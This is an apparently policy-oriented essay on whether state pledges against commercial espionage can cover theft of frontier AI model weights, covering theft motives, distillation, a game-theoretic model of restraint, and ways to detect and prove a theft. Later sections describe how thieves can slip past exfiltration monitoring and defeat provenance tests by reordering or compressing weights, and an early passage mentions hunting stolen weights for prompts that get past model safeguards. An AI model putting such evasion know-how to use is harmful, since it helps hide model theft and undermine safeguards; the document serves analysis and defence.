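If the service tests how well the model writes attack code, it is gathering national-security intelligence, which the pledge allows. The pledge still allows this if the results help Beijing decide which Chinese laboratories to subsidise, because the United States distinguishes informing policymakers from helping companies. A spy can test a model that is on sale by opening an account, so stealing a model to test it makes most sense when the company has not released it. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that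 the theft of these internal models is the real risk to American interests.

If an intelligence service steals a model to use for hacking, the type of espionage depends on whom it plans to hack. Stealing the weights to break into a foreign ministry is security espionage. But if the service wants them so it can take battery designs from foreign carmakers and give them to Chinese competitors, the theft arguably breaks the pledge against commercial espionage, because it was meant to help companies.

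The service could also search the weights for weaknesses, such as prompts that get past the model's safeguards or inputs that make it misread a satellite image. This is military intelligence if the other side's armed forces use the model, and it resembles the NSA's theft of Huawei's source code. The National Interest's *Why the U.S.-China Cyber Spying Ban Will Inevitably Fail* points out that hackers who break into software vendors may discover hidden flaws to exploit later.

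The pledge forbids an intelligence service from passing the weights to a Chinese AI developer if it stole them for that purpose. However, the service might need a company's chips and engineers to run the model. If it hands over the weights for that reason, the company gains an advantage that the service did not set out to provide.

One theft can serve all four purposes, because several departments may want the same stolen file. Defense One reported that witnesses at the July 2026 House hearing expected China to steal AI technology for both military and economic ends. The 2015 wording is unclear on whether helping companies must be the thief's only aim, the main aim or one of several. On the strictest reading, any commercial aim makes the theft a breach, however useful the model is to the army. On the loosest, a state could steal almost any frontier model without a breach, because it would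 always have a security reason as well.

Stealing older technologies could also serve both commercial and security purposes. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) notes that a manufacturer profits from making weapons based on a stolen design, and that energy technology stolen for profit can make a country less dependent on imports. One purpose usually came first in those cases, but with a frontier model both can be important from the start.

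The purpose can also change after the theft, if a service steals a model to test it and later gives it to a company. The pledge does not clearly forbid this. The economic sentence from the same summit might cover it better because it uses the word "misappropriation", which in trade secret law usually includes acquiring, disclosing or using a secret. But stolen weights soon become outdated, so a company must get them quickly to benefit, and a quick transfer suggests that the service planned it.

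### China's reasons to steal

China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said in April testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He said the best models were starting to give their users a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. In 2025 the company XBow had topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, ahead of every human. Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public, so China would "have to steal it" to learn what the model could do. AI companies also had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws.

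All of these are security reasons, and the backlog is a reason to break into an AI company even without stealing its model weights. Anthropic has since sold access to a related model, Fable 5, so Lohn's point about Mythos now applies mainly to models that nobody outside the company can use.

Lohn's remaining reason is partly commercial. Stolen weights, training methods or chips would help Chinese industry and undermine American markets and influence. He thinks Chinese developers are competing to reach the most users with cheap models that are good enough, while American developers compete to build the most capable ones. The cheap models take customers from American companies and reduce the leverage Washington would have as the world's supplier.

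A theft of this kind would probably break the pledge. Beijing could say that its aim was political and that any benefit to Chinese developers was only a means to it. That defence is weak because someone who helps a company in order to weaken a rival country still intends to help the company.

Lohn thinks some of China's incentives weigh against theft. Beijing blocks American AI services in China, and when he testified it had bought none of the American chips Washington had recently cleared for sale. He suggests that Chinese leaders may fear depending on technology that Washington could cut off or that its developers could have fitted with hidden triggers. But an intelligence service that did not trust an American model for daily work could still want a copy to study.

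### How governments treat their own models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department relied on two powers, one to control emerging technology essential to national security and one to stop exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

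A Chinese official could reasonably cite this order to argue that if Washington thinks a model is dangerous in the hands of Chinese military intelligence, those services have a good reason to study it.

The order is a weak precedent, though. The department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and by then one of Anthropic's customers had sued. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department never explained in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

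Military contracts are stronger evidence that these models are security assets. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Those prototypes became the basis of AI tools the military now runs on classified networks.

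A model's customers can change, so they are an unstable guide to whether a foreign service may steal it. The Pentagon came into dispute with Anthropic because the company wanted to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies'. If military use determined whether a model was a legitimate target, Anthropic's models would have become less legitimate targets during 2026, even as they became more capable.

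China is also starting to treat models as security assets. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), it is drafting export controls and moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. MacCarthy attributes the move to closed models to a fear that the United States could use the models to attack Chinese networks.

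All this makes it hard for either government to call a frontier model an ordinary commercial product. But governments also restrict exports of jet engines and advanced chips, which airlines and phone makers still buy. The 2015 pledge has no exception for goods that a government controls for security reasons, so stealing a controlled product for a competitor is still commercial espionage.

States' behaviour after 2015 is more worrying for AI companies. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, Porter (2017) describes what FireEye, the security firm where he worked, saw after the pledge. Chinese hackers kept breaking into American makers of defence and dual-use technology, and Porter writes that these thefts were understood to be the kind of national-security spying that states have long tolerated. Theft of genetic research, however, fell dramatically,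 and FireEye no longer saw hackers steal "unambiguously civilian technology".

The later Boyusec indictment suggests that FireEye missed some civilian thefts. Even so, if dual-use technology is by default a legitimate target for espionage, frontier models are too. Porter says analysts sometimes have to infer intent from the choice of victim. That works for a seed company but not for OpenAI, which has both civilian and military customers.

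### Object, recipient and use

A pledge could replace the test of intent with one based on the object (nobody may steal weights), the recipient (nobody may give stolen weights to a company), or the use (nobody may release stolen weights commercially). No government appears to have proposed any of these tests for AI models, though the recipient test is close to American policy.

| What the service does with the stolen weights | 2015 wording | Object test | Recipient test | Use test |
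|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the model's abilities | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Uses it for hacking | Allowed, unless the hacking is meant to help companies | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Searches it for weaknesses | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passes it to a domestic AI company | Forbidden if the service planned this when it stole the weights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed until the company releases something based on it |

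The object test is the simplest because it ignores motive, but it would restrict intelligence services the most. If the rule covered only weights, they could still steal the developer's own test results, which may describe the model's abilities well enough. They would have no good substitute, however, for using a stolen model to hack, since a developer can monitor its customers and cut them off. Werbach doubts that either the United States or China will give up its ability to find zero-days with AI, though a state can keep that ability by using its own models.

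Military models are a bigger obstacle to the object test. States are unlikely to promise not to spy on a rival's armed forces, so the rule would have to allow the theft of models that those forces use. But these are often adapted from commercial models, and an intelligence service that stole the military version would get much of the commercial one. States might accept the rule for models without military value, but few people worry about the theft of those.

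Under the recipient test, an intelligence service could steal a model's weights and use them itself, but could not pass them to a company. Unlike the 2015 wording, this test would also cover a service that stole the weights first and decided to share them later.

The test would let the service measure the model, hack with it and search it for weaknesses, but only if the service could run the model without outside help. Running a frontier model takes many advanced chips and people who know how to use them, and companies have most of both. A service without enough chips or skilled staff would want an exemption for contractors. It could make them work in government buildings and leave the files there, as contractors do with other secrets, but their engineers would still know how a rival's model was built.

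States could accept the recipient test more easily than the object test. The United States already follows something close to it, and China denies that it steals secrets for companies. But the test would be hard to apply to Chinese state-owned companies that do both military and commercial work.

The use test would be the easiest for an intelligence service to meet. The service could even give the weights to a company, as long as the company did not release them or sell products based on them. Conventus Law (2015) similarly interpreted the 2015 pledge as limiting how each country may use what it collects, not whether it may collect it.

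Such a rule would be easy to accept because it would protect very little. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post by Banerjee, argues that a state such as Russia would not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. The argument applies less well to China, where large companies already sell AI services. But even a Chinese company would do better to use the stolen model privately to produce training data, write code and run experiments, and then release a new model of its own. To prevent that, the use test would have to ban so much that it would hardly differ from a ban on giving weights to companies.

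The use test's one advantage is that a commercial release is public, so the victim may notice it. That may happen too late if the company releasing the model publishes its weights.

The recipient test is probably the best of the three bases for a pledge, because it covers the transfer that a commercial rule is meant to prevent.

### Whether distillation is theft

A company that distils a rival's model clearly wants a better product but may not be stealing anything, whereas an intelligence service that copies a model's weights is clearly stealing but may not intend to help a company.

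Distillation is "cyber-enabled" because it happens over the internet, but a distiller with a paid account is getting answers that the model's owner has chosen to sell. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* explains that American law lets a competitor buy a product and take it apart to learn how it works, which looks a lot like paying for access to a model and studying its answers. It also gives the counter-argument that a distiller wants the reasoning and learned abilities behind the product, not the product itself. This is not very persuasive, because an engineer who dismantles a rival's engine also wants the knowledge behind it.

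*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that distillation is not theft of a model. The distiller never obtains the weights or the source code. Copyright does not protect machine-written answers that lack enough human authorship, and ordinary answers are not secret because anyone with an account can get them.

He thinks the best argument for trade secret theft is that coordinated proxy accounts let a distiller learn more than an ordinary customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an American appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of life insurance quotes that were available online, but the case also involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

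Sokhansanj accepts that the answer would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence that they could. Anthropic has since reported that Moonshot found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. If that is true, Moonshot took something that Anthropic was keeping secret. Hidden reasoning fits the pledge's category of confidential business information far better than ordinary answers do.

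Using false accounts may itself be illegal. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking a website's terms of service has generally not been enough to violate the American hacking law. But Sokhansanj thinks the law might cover a distiller who uses a false identity to regain access after the developer has cut it off. Lohn was uncertain whether American law on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibits distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, nevertheless urges the government to consider sanctioning DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax under the 2023 law on trade secret theft.

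The order against Anthropic could have strengthened the case for calling distillation theft. The Commerce Department treated giving a foreigner access to the model as releasing the model, which would imply that a distiller receives controlled technology and not just answers. Harvard Law Review calls this interpretation a considerable stretch, because a user never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown points out that it also departed from the department's advice to companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In November 2026 the department's export bureau issued a new rule on remote access, but BIS (2026) describes it as covering advanced chips and servers and does not mention models.

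Even if distillation is theft, a government breaks the pledge only by conducting or knowingly supporting it. CNAS (2018) suggested that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged China to make its hacking easier to deny. Distillation is even easier to deny, because private companies can do it without the state's help and officials need only ignore it.

The wording of the 2015 pledge does not cover paying for a model's answers under one's own name, even if the seller's terms forbid training on them. Using false accounts is dishonest but not clearly theft. Extracting a model's hidden reasoning is probably theft, and would break the pledge if a government knowingly supported it to help its companies.

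American officials and analysts have made model theft harder to classify by presenting distillation as a security problem. According to CNAS, the bill against model theft describes unauthorised extraction as a national security threat. Just Security argues that the government has its own interest in keeping extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, apart from any interest in protecting companies. That may be right, but it lets Beijing argue that the abilities of American models are a security matter for China too.

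### What could survive of the commercial category

Some thefts from AI companies have no plausible security purpose. Stealing a developer's customer list or planned prices would do little except help a competitor. If an intelligence service had stolen Google's files to help Ding's start-up, few people would call it security espionage.

The best argument for still distinguishing commercial espionage when the target is a frontier model is that the distinction can depend on what a state does with the model after stealing it. An intelligence service that only tests a stolen model internally may endanger the owner's country, but it does not take the owner's customers, as a competitor given the weights could. That difference holds even if the model has many military uses, so a state could consider frontier models legitimate targets for its spies and still agree not to pass stolen ones to its companies.

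If governments accepted that line, their intelligence services would keep stolen models inside the government and turn down companies that asked for them. Victims' governments would treat giving a stolen model to a company as far worse than stealing it, much as the Obama administration treated industrial theft as worse than the theft of federal personnel records. A government accused of sharing stolen weights would deny it rather than defend it as necessary for security, though a denial alone would prove little. A government prosecuting its own officers would be better evidence. Beijing would show that it accepted the rule if it prosecuted an officer for selling a stolen American model to a Chinese laboratory and named the sale as the offence.

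If spies left makers of shopping assistants alone but kept breaking into frontier developers, the commercial category would have survived, but it would probably not cover the models that most need protecting. If Washington adopted Cohen's proposal and openly gave stolen Chinese training methods to American AI companies on security grounds, the category would hardly apply to frontier AI anymore.

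## Whether leading and trailing powers would both accept a no-theft pledge

A promise not to steal AI models is worth more to the country whose companies have the better ones. If American and Chinese agencies both stopped stealing, American companies would keep secrets that Chinese developers badly want. The United States would give up only the chance to take Chinese secrets, which its companies want much less.

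Baker sees this as a reason for other governments to refuse, and thinks the United States has persuaded few outside the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose members depend on one another too much to spy on each other. This understates the rule's support, since China and the rest of the G20 accepted it in 2015. But a government that expects to go on stealing gives up little by signing. It is harder to explain why a trailing power would keep the promise.

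Baker argues that the pledge becomes less valuable to the leader as rivals catch up. It also becomes more valuable to the follower. The leader therefore wants the pledge most when its lead is largest, which is also when the follower has the least reason to keep it.

### A repeated game

A simple model shows how large this difference can be. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. In each period, two states each decide whether to steal from the other. A state receives T if it steals while the other abstains, R if both abstain, and P if both steal.

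The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if a state does best when it steals and the other abstains (T), next best when both abstain (R), worse when both steal (P), and worst when it abstains and the other steals. Each state then does better by stealing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither stole than if both did. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models handle such games, classifies AI capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas.

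Both states would steal in a single period, but over many periods a state may abstain because the other can punish it later. Let δ be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the current one, and q the chance in each period that the other side detects a theft. After detection, both states steal in every later period.

A thief gains T − R in the current period. If the other side detects the theft, the thief loses R − P in every later period, and those losses are worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Restraint pays if the chance of detection multiplied by this loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives:

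q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

With δ = 0.9, losing 1 in every later period is equivalent to losing 9 today. Suppose the leader has T = 5, R = 4 and P = 1. By stealing, it gains T − R = 1 and risks losing R − P = 3 a period, equivalent to 27 today, so restraint is the better choice if q is at least 1/27, or about 0.04. Suppose the follower has T = 6, R = 2 and P = 1. It gains 4 by stealing and risks losing 1 a period, equivalent to 9 today, so q must be at least 4/9, or about 0.44. The leader would therefore keep the pledge even if the follower took 27 periods on average to notice a theft, while the follower would keep it only if the leader took no more than 2.25 periods on average.

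The pledge survives only if both states prefer restraint, so its survival depends on the follower's threshold. If the follower caught up completely and both states had T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, each would need a q of about 0.11. The leader's gain from the pledge, R − P, would fall from 3 to 2, as Baker's argument implies, but the pledge would be much easier to sustain.

If the follower prefers mutual theft to mutual restraint (P above R), no detection rate is high enough to deter it from cheating, because getting caught leads to mutual theft. A country with few secrets of its own could easily have this preference, since mutual theft would give it access to the leader's laboratories while exposing little that others want in its own.

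### Too few rounds, and a weak threat

The follower's threshold rises quickly as the future matters less. At δ = 0.8 it reaches 1, so the leader would have to detect every theft immediately, and below 0.8 even that would not be enough. δ can be read as the chance that there will be another round. A δ of 0.8 then means five rounds on average, or two and a half years if a round lasts six months. If AI will transform the balance of power sooner than that, the threat of future theft probably would not restrain a follower.

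A no-theft pledge is harder to sustain if one side can win outright. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models AI development as a race between two blocs, in which the first to break an agreement improves its chance of winning. The most stable agreement is the one where breaking it first improves that chance least. A follower that believed one stolen model would put it permanently ahead would have no reason to fear later consequences.

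Payoffs also change with every major release. A trailing power that signs when it is three months behind has more to gain from stealing if it later falls nine months behind, and its pledge does not account for that change.

The threat that "both steal for good" is doubtful, because the American ban on hacking for companies applies whatever China does. If Washington caught a Chinese agency passing stolen weights to a Chinese laboratory, it would not retaliate in kind against that laboratory unless the president lifted the ban. Until then, a follower that breaks a commercial pledge can expect a payoff closer to T (stealing while the other side abstains) than to P (both sides stealing), minus any other penalties the leader imposes.

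### Changing the follower's payoffs

The leader could make restraint more attractive or getting caught more damaging, and the follower's own progress could also change its incentives. The table applies the formula to the invented follower, still with δ = 0.9.

| Change | T | R | P | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| A benefit worth 1 a period, which ends on detection | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |
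| The same benefit, if it also makes stolen models more useful | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.28 |
| A penalty worth 1 a period after detection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Secrets of its own, which mutual theft would expose | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| A smaller gap, so that theft gains less | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |

The most obvious benefit to offer China is access to advanced chips. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, says China still lacks high-end chips, among other things, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, adds that Chinese chips often use incompatible software, so developers lose time adapting their models to each kind.

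It is less clear whether Beijing would restrain its spies in return. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, sets out political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic leverage. The target must need the goods more than the other side needs the trade, have no good substitute, and face a demand small enough to accept. A promise not to steal probably meets the last condition, since it would require much less of China than giving up advanced AI. The second is doubtful, because Beijing treats self-reliance as a national goal and, as of April, had not bought the newly permitted American chips. China also obtains some American chips through smuggling, which tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list among the ways Chinese developers draw on the United States in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*.

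Chips are also an awkward reward because a thief needs them to run stolen weights. The third row of the table accounts for this, and the bargain still helps, but by less. The United States also can't take back chips it has delivered. It would do better to rent out computing power in data centres, where it could cut off access, though Beijing would see this too and might refuse because of it.

In the model, a lasting penalty works exactly as well as a lasting benefit of the same size, while a one-time penalty would have to be ten times as large. Penalties are less of a burden on the leader than rewards if it never has to impose them, and the threat of sanctions did help to produce the 2015 promise. But China can now retaliate more strongly. The China Focus essay points out that it controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and has already restricted their export. If Beijing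 expects Washington to back down, the threat of a penalty hardly changes its calculation.

A trailing power with secrets of its own would have a reason to want the pledge even without rewards or threats, and China is starting to act as if it has such secrets. In mid-2026, Chinese officials discussed treating the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as an offence under national security law, according to one source in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The commerce ministry has since drafted rules against foreign theft of trade secrets. Both moves suggest that Beijing expects to lose something if others steal from it, but it can build these defences alone, and they don't show that it would give up stealing in return.

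Both governments also have reason to fear what others might do with a stolen model. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that some nations and groups could use AI to "execute complex hacking tasks". The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee describe a case in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in a matter of days, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

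The risk that a stolen model might leak from the thief to criminals makes theft less attractive, but it gives the thief a stronger reason to guard stolen copies well than to avoid stealing them. Fear of a leak can even encourage theft, because a government that fears an attack by a rival's model has a reason to want a copy.

### How large the gap is

How tempted a trailing power is to steal depends partly on how far behind it is. Until the summer of 2026, American officials and companies took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world in July on one widely used index. By mid-September, newer American models had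 pushed it down to ninth.

Raschka (2026) gives the most careful dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached an open model's score to when the company published the open model's weights. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears.

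Other measures disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 3% in the autumn, down from 15% earlier in the year. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, uses an index that combines more than 50 tests, on which the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, points to a ranking that its testers made harder in October. The Kimi model K3.1 Pro came fourth on the old version, but on the new one it scores 47 and the leading American model 65. Qi thinks the new tests, which include real software engineering and research tasks, expose a difference that the old ones missed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall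 behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months as chip controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect.

If the gap is about three months, stealing the weights of a model already on sale would save a Chinese developer about that much time, a modest gain for a risky operation. The gain is larger for models that American companies have built but not released, which none of these measures includes. It is also larger in hacking, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs as well as closed models did half a year earlier.

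A narrow gap could also make China seem more willing to stop than it is. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, data and staff from what they derive from the United States, including by distillation and espionage. If much of the catching up came from American models, a pledge that covered those methods would widen the gap again, and Beijing would know it. SCSP warns that the convergence does not show what caused it. But it also reports Anthropic's claim that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that MiniMax still had much to learn from Claude.

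### What free release does to the bargain

A trailing power that catches up would normally have secrets of its own to protect. Chinese developers have fewer such secrets because they give their best models away. An American agency gains nothing by stealing the weights of K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download.

Free release makes the pledge easier for Washington to accept, because its agencies have less to give up, and less valuable to Beijing for the same reason. In the model, the follower's R − P shrinks because mutual theft does it little harm. If R − P fell from 1 to below about 0.44 and nothing else changed, the follower would steal even if the leader were certain to catch it.

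Chinese laboratories still have training methods and unreleased models to protect, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all have some closed models. They may have more to protect in future. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users of Chinese open models to negotiate separate agreements. Chinese legal experts at a May roundtable proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models off the public internet or inside China, according to The Straits Times.

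Beijing also has reasons to keep models open. The House committees say that it uses free release to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". The committees want Congress to act against Chinese models, so they have an interest in presenting the strategy as a threat, but the instruction suggests that officials value the influence. As long as Beijing values that influence more than the secrets it gives away, a promise of protection from American spies will give it little reason to restrain its own spying.

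### Signs that interests are converging

Beijing would give the clearest sign that it expected to gain from restraint on both sides if it accused a foreign agency of stealing a particular Chinese model and proposed a mutual ban, instead of only demanding that the United States stop. In its complaints so far, it has proposed nothing that would bind its own agencies.

A lasting change in what Chinese developers publish would also be informative. If Moonshot and DeepSeek kept their best weights private for a year or more, they would have something to lose from foreign theft. A shorter delay would mean less, since a company may hold back a model to sell access to it first.

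American developers are now making distillation harder, which should help show how much China depends on American models. If Chinese models stay two or three months behind across several different benchmarks, their developers probably have less to gain from stealing than Washington fears. If the gap widens to nine months, as Ahmed warns it may, those developers will be more tempted to steal weights just as they lose a cheaper way to learn from American models.

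The two governments' dealings with each other could also provide evidence. China might buy American computing power on terms that let Washington cut off the supply after a proven theft, which would give China a material reason for restraint. Or one government might use the channel for AI incidents, which ABC News reported in September, to warn the other that criminals had stolen a dangerous model. That would show a shared interest in keeping models away from third parties, but it would be weaker evidence that either government was ready to stop stealing models itself.

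## Whether a breach could be detected and proved

In the invented example of a repeated game, the trailing power kept its promise only if the leader detected at least 44% of thefts. Nobody has measured the real detection rate. A victim may have to establish four things, and can often establish one without the others. An AI company may discover that an intruder copied its weights but never identify the intruder. Or it may recognise its own model in a competitor's product without knowing how the competitor got it.

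| What the victim must establish | Main evidence | How the evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone took the weights | Records of outgoing data and of who opened the files | The thief sends the data slowly, carries out a drive or deletes the records |
| Who took them | The hackers' tools, servers, working hours and choice of victims | Groups share tools or imitate each other |
| A government ordered it | Payments, messages, defectors, arrested officers | The evidence is secret, or the hackers also worked for themselves |
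| What the thief did with the weights | A test of whether a published model derives from the stolen one | The thief publishes nothing |

An accuser needs all four to show a breach of the 2015 understanding, because it covers only thefts that a government carries out or knowingly supports in order to help companies.

### Watching the data leave

The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Sending that takes about 22 hours over a connection capped at 100 megabits per second, and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The machines that run a model mostly send out text, and a terabyte holds well over 100 million answers of a thousand words each.

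Defenders record how much data each machine normally sends and where it goes, then investigate anything unusual. They can also block all destinations except those on an approved list. Encryption may hide what a thief sends, but not how much. Defenders have to add up the traffic over weeks as well as hours, because a patient thief can send too little each day to trigger a daily alarm.

Thieves can also make the file smaller. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) tested a compressed copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that took up 4.4 gigabytes. A full-size model of that kind takes up about 15. Companies also have good reasons to move whole models, for example to a new data centre, and a thief's transfer may look like one of these moves.

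*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter limit, under which a group of, say, 128 chips would have high-speed connections to each other but only a narrow link to the outside, wide enough for text but not for the data that chips exchange during training. The limit is designed to stop several data centres from secretly training a model together. It would also slow down anyone trying to send out the weights, but it would not stop an insider with a portable drive.

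### Who did it, and for whom

Even with a clear record of stolen data, investigators may trace the theft only to a hijacked computer in a third country. The 2015 understanding gave the US and Chinese governments no agreed way to investigate further. In *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, Mussington (2015) asked what kind of agreement it was if neither side sought to verify it. He wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, two months after the summit.

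Mussington wanted the two governments to agree on facts, definitions and a procedure for discussing disputes, and their computer emergency teams to work together. After an agreement, investigators would look for changes in the hackers' behaviour and in the systems from which they launch attacks. A group's continuing to set up new servers for break-ins, for instance, would suggest that it did not plan to stop. The framework would also help to distinguish new operations from old ones that a government had not yet shut down. That would have been useful in October 2015, when CrowdStrike reported attempted break-ins from the day after the pledge and nobody could tell whether they were part of operations begun before it.

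This approach fits ordinary commercial hacking better than the theft of frontier models. FireEye could see a trend because it was counting dozens of break-ins a month. Only a few companies have frontier models, and a thief may need only one successful theft, so a fall in the number of attacks would be weak evidence that a government had kept its word. Mussington himself thought "objective" attribution of an attack was unlikely to succeed. He expected a framework to improve the data, but China would first have to discuss suspected thefts, and it denies that such thefts happen.

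### Comparing weights

If the suspect has published its model's weights, the victim can compare them with its own. Because training starts from random numbers, two models trained from scratch have unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Further training on a copied model usually changes its weights only slightly. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

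A thief can defeat this simple comparison by reordering the model. Each layer contains thousands of small units, and swapping two of them along with their connections changes where the numbers sit in the file but not what the model does. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, found that reordering Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, cut its score against the original to 0.39 on a direct comparison. Their method multiplies pairs of weight tables so that the reordering cancels out, then compares numerical properties of the results. The reordered model scored 0.98 on that method.

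Wang and colleagues tested 55 pairs of models, and their method distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones more accurately than the existing methods they compared it with. However, one unrelated model scored 0.50 against Llama 2, while the other unrelated models they list scored below 0.1. A single score is therefore hard to interpret without scores from many unrelated models for comparison.

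Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate a probability instead. They start by assuming that the two models came from separate random starting points. They then shuffle the units of one model many times. If the assumption is right, the original order should match the other model no better than the shuffled versions do. With T shuffles, of which k match at least as well as the original, the probability of so good a match by luck is:

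p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

If the original beats all 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1 in 100. A faster version of the test can give far smaller probabilities. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models and found all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

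Reordering defeats this test too, so Zhu and colleagues built another that compares how the units respond to the same text. It gives no exact probability, but it still identified a descendant of Llama 2 no matter which one of its 32 layers they retrained from scratch.

Similar training data can mislead some tests of whether one model descends from another. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which descendants of one model and decoys from a different model were further trained on the same texts. Several existing measures mostly detected the texts' subject matter rather than the models' ancestry. But when Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts, their tests correctly treated the models as unrelated.

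Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool for tracing a model's parent can make. Their tool found the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With only 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. They advise reading the result only as "no errors at this scale".

### Testing a model's answers

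If a suspect sells access to its model without publishing the weights, the victim can compare only the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sending the same prompts to both models and counting how often their outputs match. Because good models often agree, the method also measures how often unrelated models with similar abilities match the victim's, and it treats the suspect's rate as evidence only if it is significantly higher.

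These methods make more mistakes than comparing weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model by the pattern in its single-token answers. When the test was set so that both error rates were equal, it wrongly rejected 7.3% of 165 genuine identity claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of 27,060 false ones. A company that screened a thousand unrelated services at this setting would get about 73 false alarms.

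Heavy further training can also erase the fingerprint. In the same study, one Nvidia model derived from Llama came out closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to any Llama model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) instead examines rare facts that models get wrong, but its method can't show whether a developer trained a model from scratch or substantially changed an older one.

Distillation also makes theft harder to prove, because a student model trained on a teacher model's answers comes to resemble the teacher without any theft of weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that distillation raised a student's agreement with its teacher by 1.4 percentage points. The student's weights had an ancestry score of only about 0.002, while models derived from the original averaged at least 0.855. So if a Chinese model answers much as Claude does, its developer may have stolen Claude's weights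 or may only have trained the model on Claude's answers, and the similar answers alone can't show which.

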